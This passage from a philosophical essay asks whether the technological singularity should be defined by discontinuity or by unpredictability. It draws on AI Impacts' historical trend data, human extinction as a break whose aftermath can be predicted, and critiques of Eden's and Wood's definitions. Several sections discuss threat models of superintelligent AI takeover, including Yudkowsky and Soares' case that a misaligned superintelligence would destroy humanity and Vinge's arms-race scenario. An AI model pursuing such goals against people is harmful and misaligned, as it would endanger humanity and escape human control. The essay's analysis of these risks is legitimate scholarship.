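He is right that an exponential curve has no special point. The date at which it seems to "go vertical" depends on the axes we choose. If we draw the curve from 2000 to 2050, it seems to turn sharply upwards in the 2040s. If we extend the graph to 2100, with a taller vertical axis, the turn moves to the 2090s and the 2040s look flat.

Smooth progress can also surprise people because they notice only part of it. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level while human intelligence stays the same. People are poor at telling one very unintelligent machine from another, so they notice almost no progress until machines pass through the human range and beyond it. Someone who had measured machine intelligence throughout could have predicted when this would happen by extending the line.

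But even if technology grows smoothly, human affairs may not change smoothly. A block of ice can warm steadily until it reaches its melting point, then turn to water. Kurzweil may be right that computing power grows without a break, but "human affairs, as we know them", in von Neumann's words, could still end at some point during that growth.

### Jumps that nobody should have expected

Trend discontinuities are the difficult case because researchers measure them against a forecast that failed. AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, defines a discontinuity in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation". The group measures a discontinuity's size by how many years early the progress came. It calls a discontinuity large if it is worth at least 100 years of progress at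 the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly departs from the past trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record in a series with the value expected from earlier progress, which it usually treats as either linear or exponential.

Explosives are the most dramatic example. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the best explosive took about a thousand years to go from around half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to around twice its strength, which is two doublings at 500 years each. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gives about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other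 assumptions about the trend.

AI Impacts (2019) started with around ninety suggestions and ended up with 38 trends. Grace counts ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities and 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. We can infer little from this about technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this bias. Its author found 12 big discontinuities in a list of 50 technologies, and guessed that about 4 of them would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

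A trend discontinuity is not necessarily unforeseen. The definition requires only that extending one series with one kind of curve gave a wrong forecast. Other people may have predicted the change because they had better information or drew a different curve through the same points.

How far a technology jumps ahead of its trend depends on the curve used to describe that trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Using the Royal Navy's largest warships as a guide to the earlier trend, Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size grows exponentially. However, the warships fit a hyperbola better, one that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ship size did not keep following the hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and by many measures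 nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had also foreseen the ship, since he had drawn up plans for it.

Physics can sometimes give the size of a jump in advance. Before 1957, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane, and the record for average speed stood at a few hundred knots. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a stone thrown just hard enough to land at a distance R has a horizontal speed of

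v = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest crossing is about 2,600 kilometres, which gives roughly 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. A rocket only just able to cross the ocean would therefore break the speed record many times over. Grace thinks that people watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes "could plausibly have predicted the discontinuity ahead of time". She is judging with hindsight and doesn't say that anyone did. Still, the necessary facts were available, and the break remains a large one by AI Impacts' measure, at about 500 years of progress.

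A better theory isn't always available. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists took the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a material that worked at around 30 kelvin, and in 1987 another that worked at over 90. Simply extending the earlier trend would have been more accurate than the experts, who thought they knew why it had to stop. Even a jump that nobody predicted may help to forecast what follows. Grace observes that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is a reason to predict faster progress afterwards.

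### Did the builders of the bomb see it coming?

Nuclear weapons fall somewhere between the missile and the superconductor in predictability, depending on whom we ask and when. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the bomb, even physicists did not generally think one was possible. Consulting the best experts in 1935 would therefore not have helped a forecaster predict the bomb of 1945.

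Most physicists came to find nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. The United States was soon spending heavily on them, and Grace puts the project's cost at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts suggests that the money may have come because people could already see the discontinuity "in the distance". Nobody would spend so much to improve explosives by the usual fraction of a per cent a year, so some people must have expected a jump by then.

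The builders also relied on calculation to an unusual extent. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* points out, they calculated how long a gun-type plutonium bomb would have to be and found that it wouldn't fit in an aircraft, which is partly why they turned to the implosion design. They were much less sure how powerful the bomb would be. In the betting pool before the first test in July 1945, Robert Oppenheimer guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, Edward Teller guessed 45,000, and Norman Ramsey bet on a complete failure. Even at Oppenheimer's guess, a bomb weighing about five tons would have been some sixty times as strong as TNT for its weight, a jump of more than two thousand years of progress at the old rate. So the people at the test site expected either nothing or a very large discontinuity, and knew to within minutes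 when they would find out which, while almost everyone else learned of the bomb from the news in August.

We could avoid this relativity by redefining a trend discontinuity as progress far above the best forecast that anyone could have made. A discontinuity would then be unforeseen by definition. But we would have to know the best possible forecast to tell whether a discontinuity had happened, and the missile of 1957 might no longer count as one, despite its speed.

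Whether there was a jump also depends on what we measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, and excluding development costs, a bomb like Fat Man cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The evidence is thin, and the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. But the group sensibly concludes that forecasters should look for measures that change gradually, since they are most likely to predict those correctly. A general in 1944 who knew only the cost trend could have made a reasonable guess about explosive power per dollar over the next few years, but would have been unprepared for a single aircraft to destroy a city.

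### Sudden causes and gradual effects

A gradual cause can have a sudden effect. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year after 1903, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner, so more than a decade of steady improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

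In the Surge that Max More expected, by contrast, a sudden cause has gradual effects. He doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machines, since human researchers had not yet made themselves much cleverer. Even if it did, he thought its effects would be gradual because it would depend on slower people and organisations. As evidence, he noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first.

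The mathematics partly supports his view. If someone turns a bath tap fully on, the flow of water jumps, but the level only starts to rise. A jump in the cause has become a change of growth rate in the effect. Similarly, a sudden rise in the world's ability to invent things would not immediately change the number of things already invented. An observer would see a jump in research but, at first, only a change in the economy's growth rate.

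The effects would probably be continuous, as More showed, but they could still be very fast. Their speed depends on how much of the work has to wait for people. In his example, the effects of computers were delayed because computers couldn't reorganise a company themselves. A machine that could do both the manager's job and the clerk's might not take decades to have its effect.

Gregory Benford, who also commented on Vinge, made the more general claim that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly and some kind of friction always limits runaway growth. Whether friction prevents a singularity depends on how it grows with x. If we subtract a term proportional to x from the hyperbolic equation, to get x' = kx² − rx, then x still becomes infinite at a finite date if it starts above r/k. The equation for cities includes a term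 of this kind for upkeep, and it still has a singularity. A resistance that grows with the cube of x does prevent one, and x levels off at a finite value. Benford was surely right that something always stops growth short of infinity, but growth could stop at a level far beyond anything people could live with.

Hanson has modelled how familiar economics could produce very rapid change. As Sandberg describes it, the price of machines that can replace human workers keeps falling, but at first nobody buys them because people are cheaper. Once the machines are cheap enough, employers start to replace people with them, and wages fall along with the price of computers. The economy then doubles in months instead of years. The transition could take a few years, and no quantity in the model, including wages, has to jump.

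## Would human extinction count as a discontinuity?

In Hanson's model wages fall, but the people who earned them are still alive when the transition is over. Human extinction would be a far bigger break, and some of what would follow it is easy to predict. That makes it a useful test of whether a discontinuity needs a prediction horizon. The argument goes like this:

1. Human extinction would end human affairs.
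2. Whatever ends human affairs is a discontinuity in human history.
3. People alive today can predict some things about the world after human extinction.
4. So a discontinuity in human history doesn't require that people beforehand can predict nothing about what follows.

A defender of Vinge could call Sweden's switch to driving on the right a trivial example of a predictable break, but he couldn't say that of human extinction, which would be a break with a predictable aftermath. Nobody in the 1998 exchange made quite this argument, though others have supplied its parts. Von Neumann spoke of a point beyond which human affairs "could not continue", and Bostrom remarked in 2007 that if humanity ceases to exist, its long-term future "is easy to describe".

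Bostrom points out that the human species could end by dying out or by turning into something different enough to count as a new species. The argument works only for dying out, so its premises need to be restricted to that case. If our descendants change a little in each generation until they count as a new species, human affairs may carry on without a break. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves says that such a change would not in itself be cause for concern.

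Extinction can also be gradual. If every generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from eight billion to one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Human affairs would end, but nobody could identify the year in which they broke off. We can therefore rely on the second premise only for quick extinctions. One possible case is enough for the argument, so the slow ones don't undermine it.

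### What we could foresee

After a quick extinction, the number of people, the amount of human trade and the number of Portuguese speakers would all be zero and stay at zero. Bostrom contrasts this permanence with a posthuman civilisation, which might later revert to a human condition.

Other forecasts take a little more knowledge. Head lice feed only on human blood, so they would be gone within weeks. Maize can barely seed itself because its kernels stay on the cob, so it would probably disappear from the fields within a few years. Buildings would decay roughly as they have in Pripyat, the town near Chernobyl that the Soviet authorities evacuated in April 1986, where trees now grow through the floors. A total solar eclipse will cross Cornwall on 23 September 2090 whether or not anyone lives there. The forecast about lice counts against Bostrom's Unpredictability, but the eclipse doesn't,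 because Unpredictability makes an exception for physics.

We know much less about when extinction would happen. Greaves notes that it is inevitable at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, so this is a break that we can be sure of without having any idea of its date. Estimates for the nearer future differ widely. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of humanity failing to survive the next five centuries at 30%, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than an even chance of surviving the 21st. If the risk r were the same every year, the chance of extinction within t years would be

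1 − (1 − r)^t

If the risk is constant, Leslie's figure implies a risk of about 0.07% a year and an even chance of extinction within about 970 years. Rees's implies about 0.7% a year and an even chance within a century. But the risk may well not be constant. Bostrom gives several reasons to think it might fall a great deal once humanity has survived the next few centuries. He grants that the published estimates may be too alarming, since people who think the danger is severe might be more likely to write books about it. But he finds it noteworthy that the researchers who have studied the matter closely seem to agree that the risk is serious.

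The uncertainty about the cause is more troublesome. Our species has survived volcanoes and meteorites for tens of thousands of years, so Bostrom doubts that these dangers will wipe us out soon. He expects the worst risks to come from new technology. People had thought of many of those risks only in the few decades before he wrote, and he infers that there are probably others nobody has thought of yet. A forecaster can estimate the odds of the causes she has listed but can say very little about any others.

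It would be even harder to predict what would live on Earth afterwards. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and killed off the large dinosaurs, most of the mammals that survived were small. A zoologist at the time might have guessed that large animals would evolve again, but would not have guessed that they would include whales.

### An asteroid, a pandemic and a machine

How much we could predict depends on what kills us. The table assumes in each case that everyone does die.

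| | Asteroid | Pandemic | Replacement by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Calculable years ahead, once astronomers have tracked the object | Unknown until the outbreak begins | Unknown, and dependent on what people build |
| Number of people afterwards | Zero | Zero | Zero, unless the machines choose to make some |
| The land a century later | Ruins, and few large animals | Decaying towns and plenty of wildlife | Whatever suits the machines |
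| Planets' orbits | As calculated | As calculated | As calculated, unless the machines take the planets apart |

An impact is the easiest of the three to put a date on. In 1993 astronomers discovered a broken-up comet orbiting Jupiter, and within months they worked out that the pieces would hit the planet in July 1994. They were right about the date, but they had disagreed about whether there would be much to see. The largest dark marks the impacts left were about as wide as the Earth.

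A forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth might also turn out false because people acted on it. Given enough warning, they could try to push the asteroid off course, as NASA showed on a small scale in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Astronomers predicting the 2090 eclipse don't have to consider whether someone will prevent it.

It is very hard to predict whether a pandemic would kill everyone. Bostrom imagines a disease that kills everyone it infects and wipes out 95% of humanity or more, but misses a few groups that have quarantined themselves. At today's population, 5% is about 410 million people, roughly as many as were alive in the fifteenth century. Their descendants might rebuild within a few hundred years, build a civilisation that collapses again, or settle into some way of life that nobody has tried. If the disease killed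 the last 5% as well, we could predict that none of this would happen, because there would be no people left.

So the smaller catastrophe leaves the human future much harder to predict than the larger one does. Greaves gives an example of another enormous break that leaves the future open. If a totalitarian regime used advanced technology to take over the whole world, people living shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was permanent, however permanent it looked. There would be no such doubt about extinction by asteroid. If unpredictability came from discontinuity as such, the human future should be hardest to predict after extinction, since that is the greatest break, but it is easiest to predict then.

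Surviving machines would make a difference because they would continue to act after humans were gone. Trade among people would stop, but machines might trade with one another if there were many of them and they found it worthwhile. Humans could even return, a possibility hardly worth considering after an asteroid, if a machine could read a stored genome and had a use for us. The forecasts about lice and Pripyat assume that nobody interferes, which would be false if a machine had plans for the planet's surface.

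We could also know that machines will replace us without knowing whether we should mind. According to Greaves, replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and can feel, or if they can't feel but create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well.

### A forecast that nobody will check

Human extinction makes it unclear whose predictions we mean. Chislenko pointed out that every prediction has an observer, and after extinction no observers would be left. One might conclude that the world would then be neither predictable nor unpredictable, because it could surprise nobody.

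But a prediction horizon concerns what people can forecast beforehand. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet would return around the end of 1758. He died in 1742, and a Saxon farmer saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758. Halley's death didn't make his forecast any less sound. After human extinction nobody would be left to check forecasts, but whether a forecast is sound depends on the evidence for it when it is made. The same reasoning applies to other species. Anyone who predicted in 1700 that there would be no dodos in 1800, 1900 or 2000 was right about all three years.

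It is fair to object that predicting an absence is too easy. Once we assume that there are no people, it follows that there will be no weddings in Peru and none in Chile, so a forecaster who lists a million such facts has made only one forecast. That one forecast is enough to refute strict Unpredictability, but it proves very little against somebody who says only that the future will become much harder to predict. She can reply that she meant the things that will still be going on.

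The one forecast does have some content. The fact that a species has no members this year doesn't logically imply that it will have none in a thousand years. Suppose a demographer divides the possible populations in 2200 into 16 ranges that seem equally likely to her. Learning that everyone will be dead by then would remove all 4 bits of her uncertainty. That information would matter to an engineer designing a store for nuclear waste, who needs to know whether there will be anyone to protect from it.

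### A break without a singularity

Most people wouldn't call an asteroid strike a singularity, even if it killed everyone, because it involves no acceleration and no greater intelligence. On his Transpolitica page, David Wood attributes the discontinuity to the fact that humans will "no longer be the most intelligent species on the planet". He obviously means that something will have overtaken us, although an asteroid that killed all humans and left other animals alive would also literally meet his condition.

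This objection is correct, and it limits what the argument can show. The conclusion is about discontinuities in general, so somebody could accept it and still think that the singularity in particular is inherently unpredictable, for instance because of the minds involved. To address that view, we need a case in which the arrival of superintelligence causes human extinction.

Bostrom sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse (in which civilisation keeps falling and recovering), plateau, and posthumanity. He discusses the singularity under posthumanity, as the abrupt way of reaching it. One history could still contain both the singularity and extinction, because he also lists superintelligent machines among the things that could cause extinction.

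Vinge's version of the singularity could include human extinction. In the 1998 exchange, David Brin listed a singularity and self-destruction as separate options for humanity. Vinge replied that his own version unfortunately did not "preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In a scenario he described to Anders Sandberg, two states are each trying to build a superhuman mind for military purposes, and each believes that whoever gets there first will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until, in the last few hours, they take very big chances. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

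For Vinge, a singularity that nobody survived would still be a singularity. He said only that extinction could happen, which is compatible with thinking that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable. He would have contradicted himself only if he had said that extinction would happen, or even that it was more likely than not.

### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone creates a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will wipe out humanity. They begin by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls", a distinction that also supplies the heading in their online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*. A hard call is a question about the future that nobody can answer with confidence, such as which weapons a superintelligence would use against us. An easy call is a feature of the future that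 becomes obvious when looked at the right way.

*Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review by Quirk, quotes two of the book's examples. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, although nobody could work out where each molecule will go. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, nobody can say which numbers you will pick or which will be drawn, but you almost certainly won't win.

If the lottery organisers draw six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible draws, so we have nearly 24 bits of uncertainty about the draw but only roughly two millionths of a bit about whether a given ticket will win the jackpot. In the earlier chess example, knowing the player's goal made up for not knowing the moves, but in the lottery nobody has a goal that could help us. We are confident that the ticket will lose because the draw is unpredictable and nearly all the possible draws are losing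 ones.

Their forecast about AI combines the two kinds of reasoning. According to Quirk's summary, they argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, by repeatedly adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and that nobody understands the result. The lottery part is that the system's eventual goals are therefore as hard to predict as the human taste for ice cream would have been for aliens studying our ancestors. The chess part is that a superintelligence would get whatever it wanted. On the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess program. Another page, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, gives the most likely result, which is that the machine uses up the Earth's resources "in pursuit of some end" and people die in the process.

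Bostrom's track hypothesis faced a difficulty because nobody could list all the goals that a machine might acquire by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need such a list, because if nearly every one of those goals leads to a world without people, we can predict that feature of the world without predicting the rest.

The argument depends on whether nearly every goal does lead there. We can count lottery draws, and physicists have good reasons to think that the ice has melted in almost every arrangement of the molecules in the glass. Nobody has a comparable way to count the goals that training might produce. Developers also don't pick goals blindly, since they are trying to get ones that people can live with. A lottery player who knew three of the six numbers would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of winning, and one who knew five would have a 1 in 44 chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that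 developers are like a player who knows almost none of the numbers. A critic can accept their reasoning about lotteries and still disagree about how much developers know.

This is roughly where Quirk disagrees. He accepts that machines will greatly exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat us, but he is less convinced that it would certainly choose to, rather than dutifully serve its makers. He also thinks the comparison with physics hints at the kind of confidence we have in natural laws. The website denies that the title is meant to convey "complete certitude", and according to Quirk, the book itself includes an easy call that turned out wrong. In 1972 the aeroplane carrying the flight attendant Vesna Vulović broke up about ten kilometres above Czechoslovakia. Anyone would have predicted her death, but she survived and lived until 2016.

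Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are much more hostile. They treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, and complain that it offers parables where they expected evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since by their own account critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. "Unfalsifiable" isn't quite the right word for Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast itself, which would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence and people were still here some decades later. But if the forecast came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so it ought to come with other predictions that we can test sooner.

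The forecast leaves both the method and the date open. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observes that the two men are confident about the outcome but spend little time on how soon sufficiently capable AI may appear. Like the person by the northern lake, they predict an event without giving its date, but she has seen the lake freeze before and they have no such precedent.

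Other people's estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several, which don't all refer to the same outcome. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25% for a catastrophe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, but also that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". With so much disagreement, it is hard to accept that extinction is as easy to predict as the result of the lottery ticket.

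The highest figure in the collection, 99.99%, comes from Yampolskiy, who also wrote the proof that nobody can predict all the actions of a smarter agent. He can hold both views because the proof is about particular actions, while the percentage is about their outcome. But he couldn't combine the percentage with Bostrom's Unpredictability, because anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody is making a very important prediction about the world after it arrives.

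Someone who predicts human extinction but says nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted might reply that extinction is the last event we can foresee. But she presumably doesn't expect people to reappear the following year. If she expects humans to remain extinct, she is predicting something about every later year, and she is now claiming only that we can't predict what the machines will do in those years.

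Strict Unpredictability doesn't help someone who wants to be reassuring either. If we could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, we would have no grounds for Quirk's suggestion that the machine might serve its makers.

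## Should unpredictability or discontinuity define the singularity?

Bostrom was right that the choice of definition is verbal, so nobody can prove a definition false. If someone reserves the word "singularity" for discontinuities whose aftermath people can't predict, the example of extinction shows only that there are other discontinuities, which they can call something else. But some definitions are easier to use than others, and writers have proposed so many that it is often hard to tell what a given author is predicting.

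### Lists of meanings

Damien Broderick reports in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Sandberg distinguished three meanings in 1998: the Transcension, the Wall and the Inflexion Point, at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down. Mobile phones spread this way, slowly while only the rich had them, fastest when everybody was buying one, and slowly again once nearly everybody owned one. Sandberg's later overview lists nine meanings. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, first published on the blog of MIRI, a research institute he helped found, divides writers into three schools.

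In the table, "yes" means that an event without the feature would not count as a singularity in that sense.

| Whose list | Meaning | Super­intelligence | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 1998 | Transcension | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Inflexion Point | No | Yes, until the point | No | No |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Wall | No | No | No | Yes |
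| Sandberg, overview | Accelerating change | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sandberg, overview | Self-improving technology | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sandberg, overview | Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sandberg, overview | Emergence of superintelligence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sandberg, overview | Prediction horizon | Either this | or rapid change | No | Yes |
| Sandberg, overview | Phase transition | No | No | Yes | No |
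| Sandberg, overview | Complexity disaster | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sandberg, overview | Inflexion point | No | Yes, until the point | No | No |
| Sandberg, overview | Infinite progress | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky | Accelerating Change | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yudkowsky | Event Horizon | Yes | No | Yes | In the strong claim |
| Yudkowsky | Intelligence Explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A "complexity disaster" is a crisis caused by growing complexity, which brings larger rewards but makes the whole system less stable. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. Only one of his nine meanings of "singularity" requires unpredictability, although he counts unpredictability among the three main groupings, along with accelerating change and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

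Discontinuity is missing from those three groupings and has no heading of its own in Bostrom's list or Yudkowsky's. But it is implicit in the core claim of Yudkowsky's Event Horizon school, since a future that differs in kind from the past is a discontinuity. Anyone who accepts that claim therefore believes in a discontinuity, even if they reject the school's strong claim that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

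Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to conflict. Strong believers in Accelerating Change think technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. They can't consistently extend today's curves for computing power to 2099 and also agree that nobody can predict anything after the first superhuman mind. So people who think the future is unusually easy to forecast use the word "singularity", as do people who think forecasting it is impossible, and Yudkowsky complained of seeing the schools "mashed up into Singularity paste".

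### Single definitions

Writers who settle on one definition also differ. In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, John Danaher uses the word for the time when people create superintelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea in 2010, means the kind of intelligence explosion that Good described. He sets aside a looser use, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. Kurzweil means a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly.

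*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the 21st century. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the same event if it happened in 2060. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) rejects the idea but defines it carefully. In Thorstad's definition, the growing intelligence of self-improving machines leads to a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with them.

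Treder (2009), in *Singing the Singularity*, quotes two definitions that mention prediction. The organisers of that year's Singularity Summit defined the singularity as an "event horizon" beyond which present models of the future "may cease to give reliable answers". The encyclopedia of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) defines it as a point of discontinuity at which events speed up so much that unenhanced humans can't predict or even understand them.

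| Definition | Super­intelligence | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kurzweil | No | Rapid pace | Yes | No |
| Eden and colleagues, 2012 | Implied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eden, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the explanation |
| Thorstad | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wood, on Transpolitica | Yes | Rapid pace | Yes | Yes |
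| Singularity Summit, in Treder | Strong AI or enhanced people | No | No | Possibly |
| IEET, in Treder | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kurzweil's "yes" under discontinuity refers to how people live, since he denies that there will be a mathematical discontinuity. Because the Summit's definition uses the word "may", present models could keep working after the event without contradicting it.

### Eden's event horizon

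In *The Singularity Controversy*, written for policymakers after nearly ten years of conferences and an edited book, Eden (2016) sums up the singularity as acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. His formula does not include unpredictability. Eden thinks these three features are common to all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century and distinguish those accounts from everything else.

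Unpredictability comes back when Eden explains what he means by discontinuity. He begins with a turning point in history and quotes von Neumann's remark, but then writes that the discontinuity is "best explained using the event horizon" of a black hole, because we can't understand or foresee what follows a singularity, just as we can't look into a black hole from outside. He gives almost the same explanation in *The Technological Singularity* (2016), a blog post from the same month, so this was not a slip. If unpredictability is part of the definition, it is a fourth requirement that the formula omits. A discontinuity that people had forecast well would satisfy the formula but wouldn't fit his explanation.

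Eden could answer that he means two breaks at once. He calls the arrival of superintelligence a discontinuity in our "ontological and epistemological" account of our existence, roughly a break in what there is and in what we can know about it. But either can happen without the other, as Sweden's change of driving side and the Lorenz equations show, so he would need a reason to expect them together. His reason is that a tiny improvement in solving problems and working in groups was enough for our ancestors to leave the other apes far behind. This suggests that a small difference in intelligence can have enormous effects, but it doesn't show whether anyone could foresee them.

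Eden's discussion of one critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, also makes sense only if discontinuity is a break in history. Chaisson compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by how much energy flows through them per unit of mass. According to Eden, he accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones. That is an opinion about the size of the change, and Chaisson could hold it while still accepting a horizon beyond which nobody can foresee anything about the world.

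In the same report, Eden divides singularities into two kinds by their outcomes. Artificial superintelligence might become one of the greatest threats to human existence, while people who merged with their technology would overcome disease, ageing and hunger. In telling policymakers this, he seems to assume that some of what follows a singularity can be predicted.

Eden's definition works better without the black hole analogy. Thorstad keeps the components of the 2012 definition, which he lists as a quantity, its accelerating growth and a resulting discontinuity in human history, and he adds no limit on prediction. His version even includes a forecast that, after the discontinuity, machines far more intelligent than we are will firmly control human destiny. If such machines arrived but people kept control of them, there would be no singularity by Thorstad's definition.

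### Wood's watershed

David Wood's definition on Transpolitica has four elements: the singularity is an unprecedented and radical discontinuity, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans trigger it, it lasts at most perhaps a decade, and its outcomes are "practically impossible to foresee". He insists that all four are important. He uses the analogy of the terrorist's bomb to show that unpredictability is compatible with urgency, and he also has positive reasons for including it in the definition.

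One reason to define the singularity by unpredictability or discontinuity is that weaker definitions let people use the word for much smaller changes. Wood complains that Singularity University, which runs courses on fast-improving technologies, uses "singularity" for the disruption of a single industry, such as the replacement of film by digital photography. He thinks the full idea goes far beyond that. Another reason comes from Vinge's concern with minds greater than our own. Wood expects their purposes to be as incomprehensible to us as human preoccupations are to dogs and cats.

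Wood's most interesting reason comes from an 1873 essay by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used the terms "singularities" and "singular points" for situations in which an influence too small to notice has very large results. Maxwell's examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that starts a forest fire and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". On a watershed, where an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys we go down into, prediction becomes impossible. Wood concludes that we must act before events pass beyond human influence. Unpredictability of this kind is therefore a reason to act, because a small push at the right moment could decide the outcome.

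However, a traveller on Maxwell's watershed can see that there are two valleys, and perhaps which of them has a village. In Wyoming, North Two Ocean Creek splits into one stream that flows to the Atlantic and another that flows to the Pacific. Nobody can say which ocean a leaf in the creek will reach until it passes the fork, but after that its route can be read from a map. Prediction fails at the singular point and gets easier beyond it, which is the opposite of an event horizon. Wood also describes two possible outcomes when he takes up David Brin's distinction between a positive singularity, a wiser society that ordinary people can join if they want to, and a negative one. If those are the possibilities, we don't know which will happen, but we are much less uncertain than if we couldn't foresee the outcome at all.

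Maxwell's point therefore supports a weaker fourth element in Wood's definition, that small differences beforehand may lead to very different outcomes. With that change, Wood could keep his call for early action, and his definition would no longer depend on how well people can forecast.

### A singularity that people saw coming

In an imaginary case, forecasters in 2035 publish answers to 100 questions about the world one year after the first superintelligence, such as how many people will have jobs and whether countries will still hold elections. Engineers switch on the first superintelligence in 2041. A year later, people do 3% of paid work, down from nearly all of it, most families live on payments from the state, and machines draft the laws that parliaments pass. The forecasters were right on 84 of the 100 questions.

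A good definition should allow us to tell whether the singularity has happened. If discontinuity is the standard, anyone with the employment figures can see that it has. If employment fell to 60% over forty years, people would argue about whether the change was large and quick enough to count, much as historians argue about when the Industrial Revolution began. But in this case employment falls too far and too quickly for that kind of dispute.

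Unpredictability is harder to check. Under the strict version, a single sound forecast that doesn't rest on physics alone is enough to show that there was no singularity. But we could never confirm that a singularity had occurred, because even if all 100 answers had been wrong, someone might have been able to do better.

Whether a singularity has occurred should also not depend on whom we ask. Suppose forecasters predict the events of 2042, but a nurse who never read the forecasts is astonished by them. If unpredictability defines the singularity, one has occurred for her but not for the forecasters. Wood's phrase "practically impossible to foresee" does not specify who is trying to foresee. We could choose the best-informed person living beforehand, but then later discoveries could change whether a singularity had occurred. If someone in 2090 found a notebook from 2035 that correctly predicted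 all the events, with sound reasons, we would have to conclude that the singularity had never happened.

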